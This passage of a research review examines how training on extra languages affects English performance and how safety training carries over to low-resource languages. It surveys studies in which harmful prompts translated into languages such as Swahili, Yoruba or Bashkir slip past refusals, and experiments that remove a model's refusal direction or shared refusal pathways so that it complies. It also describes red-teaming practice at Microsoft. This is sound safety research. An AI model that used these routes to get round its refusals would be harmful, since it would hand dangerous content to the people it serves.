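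Longpre and colleagues did something similar for many pairs of languages, with models of 2 billion parameters. One model learned a single language from 42 billion tokens, and another learned that language and a second one from equal amounts of each. They then counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss in the target language. If the second language had no effect, the answer would be 84 billion, half of them in the target language. Their transfer score is

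score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs) / (tokens the monolingual model needs),

so zero means no effect and a negative score means harm. The average was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Taken at face value, the bilingual models needed about 12% and 20% more text in the target language than the monolingual ones. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred pairs directly and estimated the rest from cheaper experiments.

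These figures are probably far too pessimistic for the English assistant. Half of the bilingual models' training text was in the second language, compared with 5% of the assistant's. For language pairs that interfered with each other, the interference also weakened as the models grew, with the score moving towards zero.

### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether the number of languages matters. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. In every model, 40 billion tokens were English, and the other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages with the most text.

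Foroutan and colleagues divided the 60 billion tokens among languages in two ways. Natural sampling gives each language a share proportional to its amount of text, w. Temperature sampling makes the share proportional to w^(1/τ), which favours languages with less text more as the temperature τ rises. They set τ to 3.3, so a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets only about 8 times as many tokens.

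| Other languages | English loss, natural | English loss, temperature | English score, natural | English score, temperature | Tokens for the 25 largest, natural | Tokens for the 25 largest, temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% | 60.1 billion | 60.1 billion |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4% | 43.8% | 55.8 billion | 40.2 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% | 55.1 billion | 30.5 billion |
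| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1% | 42.4% | 55.0 billion | 25.3 billion |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% | 55.0 billion | 22.1 billion |

Under natural sampling, English loss barely changes and shows no trend. The differences in average score on English benchmarks are within the margin of error of about 1.9 points.

This result is less surprising given that, under natural sampling, the 300 smallest of the 400 languages together had only about 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the training text. Adding a small amount of text in hundreds of rare languages evidently does not harm English. This should reassure developers worried about language leakage, but it doesn't show what would happen if they added large amounts of text in 300 more languages.

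Temperature sampling comes closer to testing that, and English loss rises at every step when it is used. The total rise of 0.032 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 3% less probability. The benchmark score falls by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

The amount of English was the same in every run, so the rise in English loss must come from the mix of other languages. The 25 largest languages had almost two thirds of their tokens reassigned to smaller ones. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English had been benefiting from related languages such as German and French, and that text in rare languages is noisier. In support, they found that when models were trained on no English, English loss fell as the share of high-resource languages grew.

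In those runs, English performance correlated slightly more strongly with the amount of Slavic text (0.85) than with the amount of Germanic text (0.81), so relatedness to English can't be the whole explanation. The experiment changed the shares of large groups of languages together, so it cannot separate the effect of related languages from that of plentiful or cleaner text.

The table shows that with 25 languages, the two methods gave almost the same English loss, but natural sampling scored 7 points higher on the benchmarks. This gap is harder to explain, because if transfer from German and French had caused it, the loss should have been lower too.

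Foroutan and colleagues also didn't train a model on only the same 40 billion English tokens, which would have taken about seven hours on the machines they used. Without that comparison, their results don't contradict Gamayun's. The Gamayun team compared one language with four and found harm, while Foroutan and colleagues compared 25 languages with 400 and found little or none. Going from one language to a few may do more harm than adding all the later ones.

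### Keeping the intended language out of the sampling

Foroutan and colleagues fixed the English share before dividing the rest among the other languages. A developer who applies temperature sampling to the whole corpus also reduces the English share. The Gamayun team did this when training models on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table gives the final perplexity (lower is better).

| Sampling | English | Russian | Bulgarian | Telugu |
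| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to text | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| Temperature 1.43 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| Temperature 3.33 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

UniMax gives languages equal shares but caps how often it repeats the text of small ones, here at six times. It was the worst method for English and Russian and did not help Telugu. The higher temperature helped the smaller languages but clearly hurt English. Expressed as loss, English got worse by 0.13, about four times the largest rise in the experiment by Foroutan and colleagues, although the two studies used different data.

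If the English assistant's other languages follow the uneven distribution sketched earlier, from 125 billion tokens for the largest to 4 billion for the smallest, applying a temperature of 3.3 to the whole corpus would cut the English share from 95% to about 20%. If the developer instead fixed English at 95% and applied the temperature only to the other languages, the largest of them would drop to 34 billion tokens and the smallest would rise to 12 billion. The developer would then need three times as much text in the smallest language, or would have to repeat the existing text.

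### What doubling the number of languages costs

Longpre and colleagues also fitted a scaling law that includes the number of languages, K:

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β.

Here D counts only tokens in the language whose loss the formula predicts. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

The term with N is the loss from having too few parameters. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, so this term grows as the number of languages, K, increases, which is what "the curse of multilinguality" originally meant. The term with D is the loss from having too little text. They found ψ = −0.04, so this term shrinks slightly as K increases, because text in other languages makes up for some of the missing text.

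Doubling the number of languages, K, multiplies the capacity term by 2^0.11, or about 1.08, and the data term by 2^−0.04, or about 0.97, if each language keeps its tokens. To return both terms to their old values, the model has to be 2^(φ/α) times as large and each language needs 2^(ψ/β) times as many tokens. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) put these factors at 1.18 and 0.83 in *ATLAS*, a summary of the study for Google Research. Training compute is proportional to model size times total tokens.

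| When doubling K, the developer keeps | Model size | Tokens per language | Total tokens | Compute | Change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| total tokens the same | ×1 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×1 | both terms grow by about 8% |
| tokens per language the same | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 | capacity term grows by 8%, data term shrinks by 3% |
| loss the same | ×1.18 | ×0.83 | ×1.66 | ×1.96 | none |

The calculated growth of the data term under a fixed total depends on β being about 0.15, a value derived from the published factors. One model for twice as many languages takes 1.96 times the compute, almost as much as two separate models that each cover half of the languages. Covering four times as many languages takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens, or 3.8 times the compute.

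If languages are added and each keeps the same number of tokens, loss rises unless the data term is about three times as large as the capacity term. Adding languages can therefore help a large model that is short of text, but it hurts a small model that has plenty. English is the language most likely to have plenty of text, which fits another of the study's findings, that training on many languages reduced efficiency most for English. A multilingual tokenizer alone made training less efficient, even when all the text was in one language.

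The formula doesn't fit the English assistant, because Longpre and colleagues gave every language in a mixture the same number of tokens. Setting K = 31 would count a language with 4 billion tokens the same as English with 9.5 trillion, and would greatly overstate the harm.

Which languages a developer adds also matters. Longpre and colleagues tested scaling laws on language mixtures that they had not used to fit the formulas. A version of ATLAS that gives separate weights to the languages most often trained alongside the target explained 82% of the variation in loss. The law that He, Benhaim and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* explained 70%. Under that law, the loss in a language family depends only on that family's own share of the text, which would mean that the developer of an English model could ignore which unrelated languages make up the rest.

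### The quality of the other text

Some of the harm that researchers have blamed on training on other languages may come from low-quality text. The Gamayun team trained bilingual models on the same English text with varying amounts of Russian or Chinese from mC4, a large multilingual web corpus. Adding more Russian steadily improved the models' Russian. Adding more Chinese barely improved their Chinese beyond a certain amount, and it worsened their English more than adding Russian did. The team had found advertisements, leftover web code and near-empty pages in mC4, especially outside English, and suspected that its Chinese text was worse than its Russian text. They acknowledged that Chinese also differs more from English than Russian does, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of text quality.

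DatologyAI, a company that selects and cleans training data, trained models of 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages (*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, 2026). The company always curated the English half by filtering it for quality and adding rewritten text. It either curated the other half similarly, with methods adapted to the language, or took a random sample from FineWeb2.

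Curating the other half improved English results in 12 of the 13 pairs. The average relative gain was 1.2% on a combination of a broad academic exam and grade-school science questions, which would raise a score of 45% to about 45.5%. Such a small change would mean little in a single pair. But if curation had no effect and each pair were equally likely to improve or worsen, 12 or more would improve less than 0.2% of the time.

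DatologyAI concludes that the curse of multilinguality results from correctable faults in the data. Its experiment supports a narrower claim, because every model was trained on the same share of text in the other language. Models did better in English when the French text was of higher quality, but they might have done better still with no French. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

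DatologyAI's larger runs show how little text a model needs to learn a language. It trained models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, of which 7.75% were in the 13 other languages, or about 6 billion tokens per language. The models matched or beat several open models trained with four to ten times as much compute. The assistant's other languages average 17 billion tokens each. So a share of text too small to affect English can still teach the model languages that need safety testing.

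### When the intended language has little text

For most languages, there isn't enough text to train a model on the intended language alone. MADLAD-400, the web corpus behind ATLAS, has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. Training a model on 100 billion tokens of Swahili from this corpus would mean repeating each page about 130 times. In this situation, text in other languages adds information that the developer can't get any other way.

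Foroutan and colleagues tested whether English or a related language does this better. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on two overlapping groups of languages, Slavic languages (such as Belarusian, Czech and Polish) and languages written in Cyrillic (such as Kazakh, Tajik and Uzbek). For each group, they gave a growing share of a fixed budget to English, to Russian or to both equally.

At first, replacing text in the smaller languages with text in the larger one had little effect on the smaller languages' loss. English and Russian worked about equally well as the larger language up to half of the budget. From about 60%, when there was little text left in the smaller languages, Russian worked slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss.

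Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English text covers more subjects, while Russian shares more grammar and vocabulary with many of the smaller languages. The difference between the two may be larger than it looks, because both sets of models were trained on both languages. When English made up half of the training budget, Russian made up 11%, and when Russian made up half, English made up 15%.

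ATLAS's transfer scores also ranked English among the five best training partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language. French followed with 16, Spanish with 13 and, less predictably, Hebrew with 11. Related languages did well too. Swedish and German helped Norwegian most, and Indonesian helped Malay. But a developer can't assume that the benefit is mutual. Across all pairs, the benefit in one direction had almost no relation to the benefit in the other (a correlation of −0.11), although closely related pairs such as French and Spanish tended to help each other equally.

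These scores come from models trained on 42 billion tokens in the target language. The scores were higher earlier in training, so a partner language may help more when the target language has much less text.

A developer can also take a finished multilingual model and continue training it on the intended language. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch, using models of 2 billion parameters. Their multilingual model had been trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages. Starting from it gave better results until the model had been trained on 144 to 283 billion tokens of the intended language, depending on the language. After that, training from scratch was better. Larger models took longer to reach this point.

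A serious English training run easily passes that point. Reaching it would take at least 18 passes over all the Hindi text in MADLAD-400, and 187 over all the Swahili text. For such languages, starting from a multilingual model is the obvious choice. Like any product built on a multilingual base, the new model then starts with all the base model's other languages.

Developers can also translate English text into the intended language. DatologyAI tried this for Hindi, Bengali and Arabic. Translations of randomly chosen English documents hardly improved on the ordinary web text, but translations of documents that a classifier had rated as high quality raised scores by 5.1% on average. Carefully selecting and cleaning text for each language did better than either kind of translation.

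Improving the English part of the corpus also helps the other languages. When DatologyAI curated only the English half of the training data for its bilingual models, scores in the other language rose by an average of 3.9%, with gains in every language except Bengali. Curating both halves raised scores by an average of 16.9%, so most of the gain came from improving the other language's own data.

When a developer trains a model on a few languages, the intended one may do best with somewhat more than an equal share of the text. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens in total of English, Dutch and Chinese. Giving any one of these languages somewhat more than a third of the text improved results in that language, but an even larger share did not always help further.

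An even split was therefore not the best choice in these experiments, though they used 100 million tokens, a thousandth of what Foroutan and colleagues used.

### A model with a focus on Russian

Gamayun is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that supports 12 languages, with special emphasis on Russian. Its developers chose the languages based on business priorities and available data, and kept the list short to limit interference between them.

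After seeing the harm to English in their own small experiment, the Gamayun team split the training into two stages. English made up about 37% of the tokens in the first stage and about 70% in the second. They also trained a comparison model with more than 70% English from the start, which was ahead on English benchmarks during the first stage. After the switch, the two-stage model caught up in English and stayed ahead in the other languages, even though it was trained on less English overall.

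The switch also cut the share of mC4, the lower-quality web corpus, from 64% to 16%, so better text may explain part of the late improvement. Other evidence on the order of languages is mixed. Foroutan and colleagues started with English or a few large languages and added the rest later. This did not improve the final results in the other languages, and English gained only because those models were trained on more of it. *Language Exposure Matters* likewise found that mixing languages throughout worked better than introducing them in stages. Gamayun's developers included all 12 languages from the beginning and changed only the proportions. DatologyAI changed the proportions in the opposite direction, raising the share of other languages from 5% to 10% and then 20%, but did not compare this with a constant share.

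The finished Gamayun model, trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, scored highest among models of its size on MERA, a set of Russian tests. It also beat a Llama model of similar size trained on 9 trillion tokens. So a model can do well in its intended language even when most of its later training text is in English.

Post-training covered fewer languages than pre-training. About 18% of the 2.3 million examples were in Russian, and the rest were in English. There were no examples in the other ten supported languages, so whatever the model learned about following instructions or refusing requests in those languages had to carry over from English and Russian.

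### Larger models and other abilities

The controlled experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most used 3 billion or fewer. Much larger multilingual models exist, such as Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens from DatologyAI's corpus. But it has no English-only counterpart, so we can't tell from its good results how the other languages affected its English.

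Extrapolating from the small models in these experiments to today's leading models is risky. The leading models are far larger and have trained on far more text, and in ATLAS, transfer between languages improved as models grew but worsened as they trained on more text.

The small models were also too weak to reveal some kinds of harm. In the experiment with 25 to 400 languages, they scored only 27% to 31% in English on a broad academic exam where guessing gives 25%, so their scores had little room to fall. Most of the other tests covered reading comprehension and common sense.

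The best evidence on reasoning comes from post-training. *English is Not All You Need* found that adding one language at that stage improved English mathematics, though the share of configurations that improved English was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 86%. None of the pre-training experiments tested how the amount of text in other languages affects a model's ability to write computer code, so a developer of an English coding assistant would have to run that comparison.

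Foroutan and colleagues also did not test style. A model could keep its exam scores and still pick up phrasing from translated web pages, and neither loss nor multiple-choice questions would reliably reveal it. People would have to compare English answers from two models trained on the same English text, one with the other languages and one without. The comparison would have to follow post-training, which Foroutan and colleagues left out, because post-training could reduce or hide differences in how the models write.

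## How far safety training in one language carries over to others

In a language without safety examples, a model refuses harmful requests only if what it learned in other languages carries over.

### Recognising a harmful request

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Safety training in English teaches the model to refuse when it detects the activations that harmful English requests produce. A harmful request in Swahili triggers the same refusal if it produces similar activations. If its activations are more like those of an ordinary request, the model tries to help.

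This makes partial knowledge of a language risky, because a model can understand a request well enough to help with it without recognising it as harmful. A model that barely knows the language mostly gives useless answers, and one that knows it well recognises most harmful requests. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| How well the model knows the language | Relevant answers (including refusals) | Harmful share of relevant answers | Harmful share of all answers |
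| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barely | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Partly | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Well | 98% | 5% | 5% |

The attack success rate in the last column is the product of the two columns before it. It is highest in the middle range, even though the model refuses a larger share of the requests it understands there than in the language it barely knows.

Real models produce such answers. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a grammatical, coherent Swahili answer in which a small Mistral model complied with a harmful request. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that answered a general-knowledge question correctly and then failed to refuse a harmful request in the same language. These two examples don't show how common such failures are.

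In an early test, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) put 2,800 prompts to four chatbots in English and up to nine other languages, using only languages the models could already converse in. On average, 8.0% of the English answers were unsafe, compared with 22.9% in the other languages. Some of these languages were rare in the training data, with Chinese, for instance, making up only 0.13% of Llama 2's pre-training data. Telling ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language cut its unsafe answers outside English by 42%, so it could evidently recognise more of the harmful requests than it normally refused.

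### What safety training did to Llama 2

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried to find out which stage of training causes the gap between languages. They translated harmful English prompts by machine, translated the models' answers back into English and had GPT-4 sort them into three groups. A harmful answer engaged with the request, a harmless one recognised the harm and refused, and an irrelevant one was nonsense or missed the point. They then calculated two rates:

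harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful + harmless answers)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant answers / all answers

The attack success rate is the "following rate" multiplied by the harmful rate. A refusal counts towards the following rate, because the model has to understand a request to refuse it. The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it can be much higher than the attack success rate.

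The first tests were on GPT-4 itself. In nine high-resource languages, its harmful rate was at most 2% and its following rate at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, its harmful rate was between 25% and 38% and its following rate between 65% and 82%. The average attack success rate calculated from these figures was below 1% in the high-resource languages and 22% in the low-resource ones.

GPT-4's developer had released only the finished model, so Shen and colleagues turned to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, for which Meta had released versions from before and after chat training. They also trained two versions of their own on an English safety dataset translated into the test languages. One used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The other added reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers and training favours high-scoring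 ones.

The test used five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). The table gives averages for each group, with attack success rates calculated from the published figures for each language.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource | Attack success, high-resource | Attack success, low-resource |
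| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 25% | 20% |
| Translated fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% | 22% | 20% |
| Translated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% | 22% | 18% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% | 32% | 21% |

The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses at about the same rate in high-resource and low-resource languages. Meta's chat training cut that rate by 42 points in high-resource languages but only 23 in low-resource ones. Training on translated examples also worked better in high-resource languages.

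The attack success rate in low-resource languages stayed around 20% in all four versions. In high-resource languages, Meta's chat training raised it from 25% to 32%, because the model gave far more relevant answers. The chat model therefore gave harmful answers more often in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, the opposite of GPT-4's pattern.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on one language at a time. Training on English examples lowered the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%. It lowered the average in the other four high-resource languages only from 75% to 71%, and didn't lower the average in the low-resource languages. Training on Kamba examples didn't help in Kamba, where the rate went from 74% to 75%.

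The reward model's accuracy helps explain why reinforcement learning had so little effect. Given two answers, the model picked the better one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. Guessing would get 50%, so training in low-resource languages rewarded answers more or less at random.

### Whether the cause lies in pre-training

Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck lies in what the model learned about each language during pre-training. The base model had almost no gap in harmful rate between languages, so the gap must come from how the model responds to safety training. Imbalanced safety examples can't explain the results of translated fine-tuning, because each language had the same examples.

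Poor translation is another possible explanation. Shen and colleagues translated the training examples, the test prompts and the answers with a fairly small model of 1.3 billion parameters. If it translated Kamba poorly, Llama 2 was learning from garbled examples and GPT-4 was grading garbled answers. Training in Kamba would then fail however much Kamba Llama 2 had seen in pre-training. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the noise from translation and say they couldn't afford a high-quality human evaluation.

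The two language groups also reflect how much text exists in a language, which can differ greatly from how much of it was in Llama 2's training data. Chinese, for example, is in the high-resource group but made up only a tiny share of that data.

Shen and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from comparing Llama 2 with ALMA, a translation model that Xu, Kim and colleagues made by training Llama 2 on more text in several languages (*A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, 2023). Shen and colleagues gave both models the same translated fine-tuning. ALMA's harmful rate was then 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource languages (68.2% against 70.6%) and high-resource ones (55.0% against 57.4%).

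A difference this small could be due to chance. The harmful rate counts only relevant answers, which were less than a third of the total in low-resource languages. Even with 500 prompts per language, only about 700 answers from each model would count, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points.

The larger problem is that the text Xu and colleagues added when training ALMA was in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English, none of which is among the five low-resource languages that Shen and colleagues tested. The comparison therefore can't show whether more Hausa text in pre-training makes safety training work better in Hausa. A better test would compare two models that differ only in the amount of Hausa in their pre-training data. Both would get the same safety training, and Hausa speakers would grade their answers.

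Many researchers share the suspicion about pre-training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds that several identify uneven pre-training coverage as the main obstacle to transfer. But the review relies on Shen and colleagues for this point, so its support is only partly independent.

### Looking for the English refusal signal

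Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether a harmful request in another language registers as one in English does. They usually start by calculating a refusal direction:

r = average activations for harmful prompts − average activations for harmless prompts

The further a prompt's activations at one layer of the model lie along a particular direction, the more strongly the prompt pushes the model to refuse.

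Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied 14 languages and found that their refusal directions were roughly parallel. But harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups in English, and these groups were closer together in other languages. The harmful prompts that the models failed to refuse lay between the two groups. The paper also points out that a model has to recognise harm before it can refuse, and that other research has found separate internal signals for recognising harm and for refusing. A model can therefore have a working refusal signal in a language and still fail to trigger it.

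A silhouette score measures how separate the groups are. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. The score alone is a poor guide to safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), yet the model failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

Oppong and colleagues looked for the English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated a refusal direction for each language, r_L, and measured how much of the English direction, r_E, it contained:

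retained share = (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E) × 100%

A score of 100% means that harmful prompts in the language push the model along the English direction as strongly as English ones do, and 0% means that they don't push it that way at all. Across three models and four languages, the score was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations, and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other African languages.

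Oppong and colleagues describe this as correlational evidence. The tokenizers broke Amharic into so many fragments that the fragmentation alone may have distorted the activations. The study also had no comparison language such as German, in which small models refuse reliably, so it's unclear how large the retained share has to be for refusal to work.

### Changing the signal

Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's activations and observing how its answers change. When Wang and colleagues removed the English refusal direction from several models, the models complied with far more harmful requests in every language tested. Removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. Refusal in these languages therefore depends on a shared signal.

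Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. The share of harmful prompts that Gemma 2 9B didn't refuse fell to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, it fell only from 58% to 28%.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse. In English, the normal share was 4.9%.

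| Language | Normal | English signal removed | English signal added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

In Belarusian, the English signal almost completely controlled refusal. Adding it pushes the model towards refusing whether or not the model has recognised any harm. The model can therefore refuse in Belarusian, and the quarter of harmful prompts it normally fails to refuse probably don't trigger the signal strongly enough. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model failed to refuse more than 40% of the prompts even with the signal added.

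These figures count every answer that isn't a refusal, including nonsense, so the true attack success rates in Bashkir and Tajik may be much lower than 88% and 92%. In Belarusian, where the model is probably more fluent, the normal attack success rate was 16%.

Ivanova also found that a refusal direction from one language can affect behaviour in another without resembling that language's own direction. At the layer used for the experiment, the Bashkir and English refusal directions were almost at right angles (cosine similarity of about −0.01), yet adding the English direction more than halved the number of prompts the model didn't refuse. The two directions were more similar in later layers. The low retained shares that Oppong and colleagues found, mostly at a single layer, therefore don't prove that English safety training has no effect in those languages.

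Miao and colleagues intervened on a finer scale. They identified neurons that contribute to refusals, traced the connections between them across layers, and picked out the pathways that English shares with each of nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Nepali. They then set the activity in the shared pathways to its average level for harmless prompts. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random pathways.

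On one set of prompts, disabling the shared pathways raised the average attack success rate in languages other than English from 33% to 92% in Qwen3 8B and from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling random pathways changed it by less than half a percentage point. On a second set, disabling the shared pathways raised the rate by less, but still by far more than disabling random ones did.

Refusals in these languages thus depend partly on the same components as refusals in English. Miao and colleagues found that languages with more shared pathways were safer to begin with, but this correlation doesn't show that a lack of shared pathways causes the failures. More training text in a language could produce both the pathways and the safety.

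### The semantic bottleneck

If some layer of a model represents meaning in much the same way in every language, safety training would most naturally transfer there. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, looked for such a layer by giving models the same questions in several languages. At each layer, they calculated one silhouette score with the activations grouped by question and another with them grouped by language. They defined the semantic bottleneck as the layer where the question score exceeds the language score by the most.

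The activations clustered by language in the early and late layers, but near the middle, a question and its translations clustered together. This bottleneck was at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Across the seven models tested, its position ranged from 44% to 68% of the way through the layers.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests from the activations at the bottleneck, using only English, Chinese and Korean examples. Its accuracy in Swahili depended on how well the model scored on a Swahili exam. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the relationship followed a curve:

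accuracy = c × (1 − a × e^(−b × exam score))

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Accuracy rises steeply and then levels off, which suggests that a model needs basic Swahili before it can recognise harm, and that further improvement helps less and less. The fit is very close (R² = 0.988), but a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a few models from one family. The larger models in that family may also be better at recognising harm for reasons unrelated to Swahili.

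A model may not refuse a request even when the harm is recognisable. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B safety training in English, Chinese and Korean, using six standard methods. On one set of test prompts, the attack success rate in English fell to 2% or less. The training included no examples in Swahili or Bengali. The rate in Swahili was 56% before training and between 44% and 57% after it, while the rate in Bengali fell from 27% to between 11% and 19%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same methods reduced the Swahili rate from 46% to between 19% and 38%, so transfer to the same language can differ a lot between models.

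Yang and colleagues used a method they call LASA, which gives Qwen2.5 7B the classifier's output while training it to answer. The model's rate of harmful answers in Swahili fell to 13%, although they had added no text or safety examples in Swahili. The model must already have learned enough Swahili in pre-training to recognise many of the harmful requests, but ordinary safety training had not taught it to use that knowledge to refuse them.

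The choice of layer also mattered in a test on Llama 3.1 8B. Reading the activations at the bottleneck gave an average attack success rate of 2.8% across ten languages, while reading them at the final layer gave 8.0%, worse than the best ordinary method. This test varied the layer directly, and its results support the idea that safety training transfers better when it acts on the middle layers.

These results complicate the conclusion that the bottleneck lies in pre-training, because changing only the safety training removed most of the failures for Swahili in Qwen2.5 7B. More pre-training text may still be the only way to teach a model to recognise harm in a language it hardly knows.

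### More text can raise or lower the risk

Adding text in a language can help safety training reach that language, but it also makes the model better at carrying out harmful requests in it. Shen and colleagues' results show how these effects can cancel out. They tested GPT-4 and Llama 2's chat version in the same five low-resource languages. GPT-4 had a lower harmful rate (30%, compared with 57%) but a higher following rate (71%, compared with 37%), and both models had an attack success rate of about 21%.

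The two models differ in much more than their training text, so this comparison can't measure the effect of adding text. It also counts all harmful answers equally, though GPT-4's were probably more useful to someone with bad intentions.

Results from other models are mixed. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that across ten languages, models with higher general accuracy in a language tended to give fewer unsafe answers in it (a rank correlation of −0.70). *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), in which researchers graded every answer by hand, found that the choice of language affected how often models gave nonsensical or unrelated answers but had no statistically significant effect on how often they gave harmful ones (p = 0.089). *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of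 61 model configurations failed most often in English.

The timing of the extra text may matter too. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which teaching new languages to a model that already had safety training weakened its refusals, even though the new examples were harmless. A company that adds a language to a finished product therefore can't assume that the original safety training will still work.

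The hypothetical English assistant can probably use many of its 30 other languages, but its developer can't tell from the token counts which ones fall in the risky middle range. Adding text in the smallest languages could move some of them out of that range and others into it. To find out, the developer would have to measure the following rate and the harmful rate in each language before and after adding the text.

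## Deciding whether to test other languages: what developers have done

A developer who releases a model for English has to decide whether to test its safety in other languages. Most have based this decision on the languages they meant to support or the data they deliberately collected, and few on what the model could do in other languages.

The table compares nine releases from 2023 to 2025. "None named" means the developer published safety results without saying which language it tested in. It may have tested several, but outsiders can't tell.

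| Model | Training text in other languages | Languages the developer intends or supports | Languages tested for safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | under 0.2% in any one identified language | English | English |
| Phi-3 (April 2024) | no curated multilingual data | mainly English | English |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | over 5%, in more than 30 languages | English | English |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | more languages than it supports | 8 | the 8 supported |
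| Phi-3.5 (August 2024) | multilingual, share not given | at least 8 | English, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish |
| Phi-4 (December 2024) | about 8% | mainly English | none named |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | 200 languages in total | 12 | none named |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | "mostly English" | not specified | none named |
| Olmo 3 (late 2025) | whatever passed the English filters | English | none named |

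Developers published safety results in named languages other than English for only two of these releases, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3.5. Both releases added official support for other languages.

### Phi-3: English data, English tests

Phi-3 is a family of small Microsoft models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company looked for unsafe behaviour and trained the models to avoid it, in what it called a "break-fix" cycle. Each round had five steps:

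1. Collect or write safety examples.
2. Train the model on them.
3. Run automated safety tests.
4. Give the most promising versions to the AI Red Team, an independent group within Microsoft that tries to make models produce harmful content.
5. Use the weaknesses found to plan the next round of training.

On a set of the red team's prompts, the cycle reduced harmful content by 75% on average.

The red team worked in English because Microsoft had not trained the original Phi-3 models on curated multilingual datasets. The testers imitated users who simply ask for harmful content and users who try publicly known tricks, including simple encodings of the text. They therefore checked whether encoded English could get past the model's safeguards, but did not test ordinary requests in other languages, such as Spanish.

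Testing only in English also limited what the cycle could fix. The red team's findings shaped the next round's safety examples, so a failure that appeared only in Spanish would not have led to new examples.

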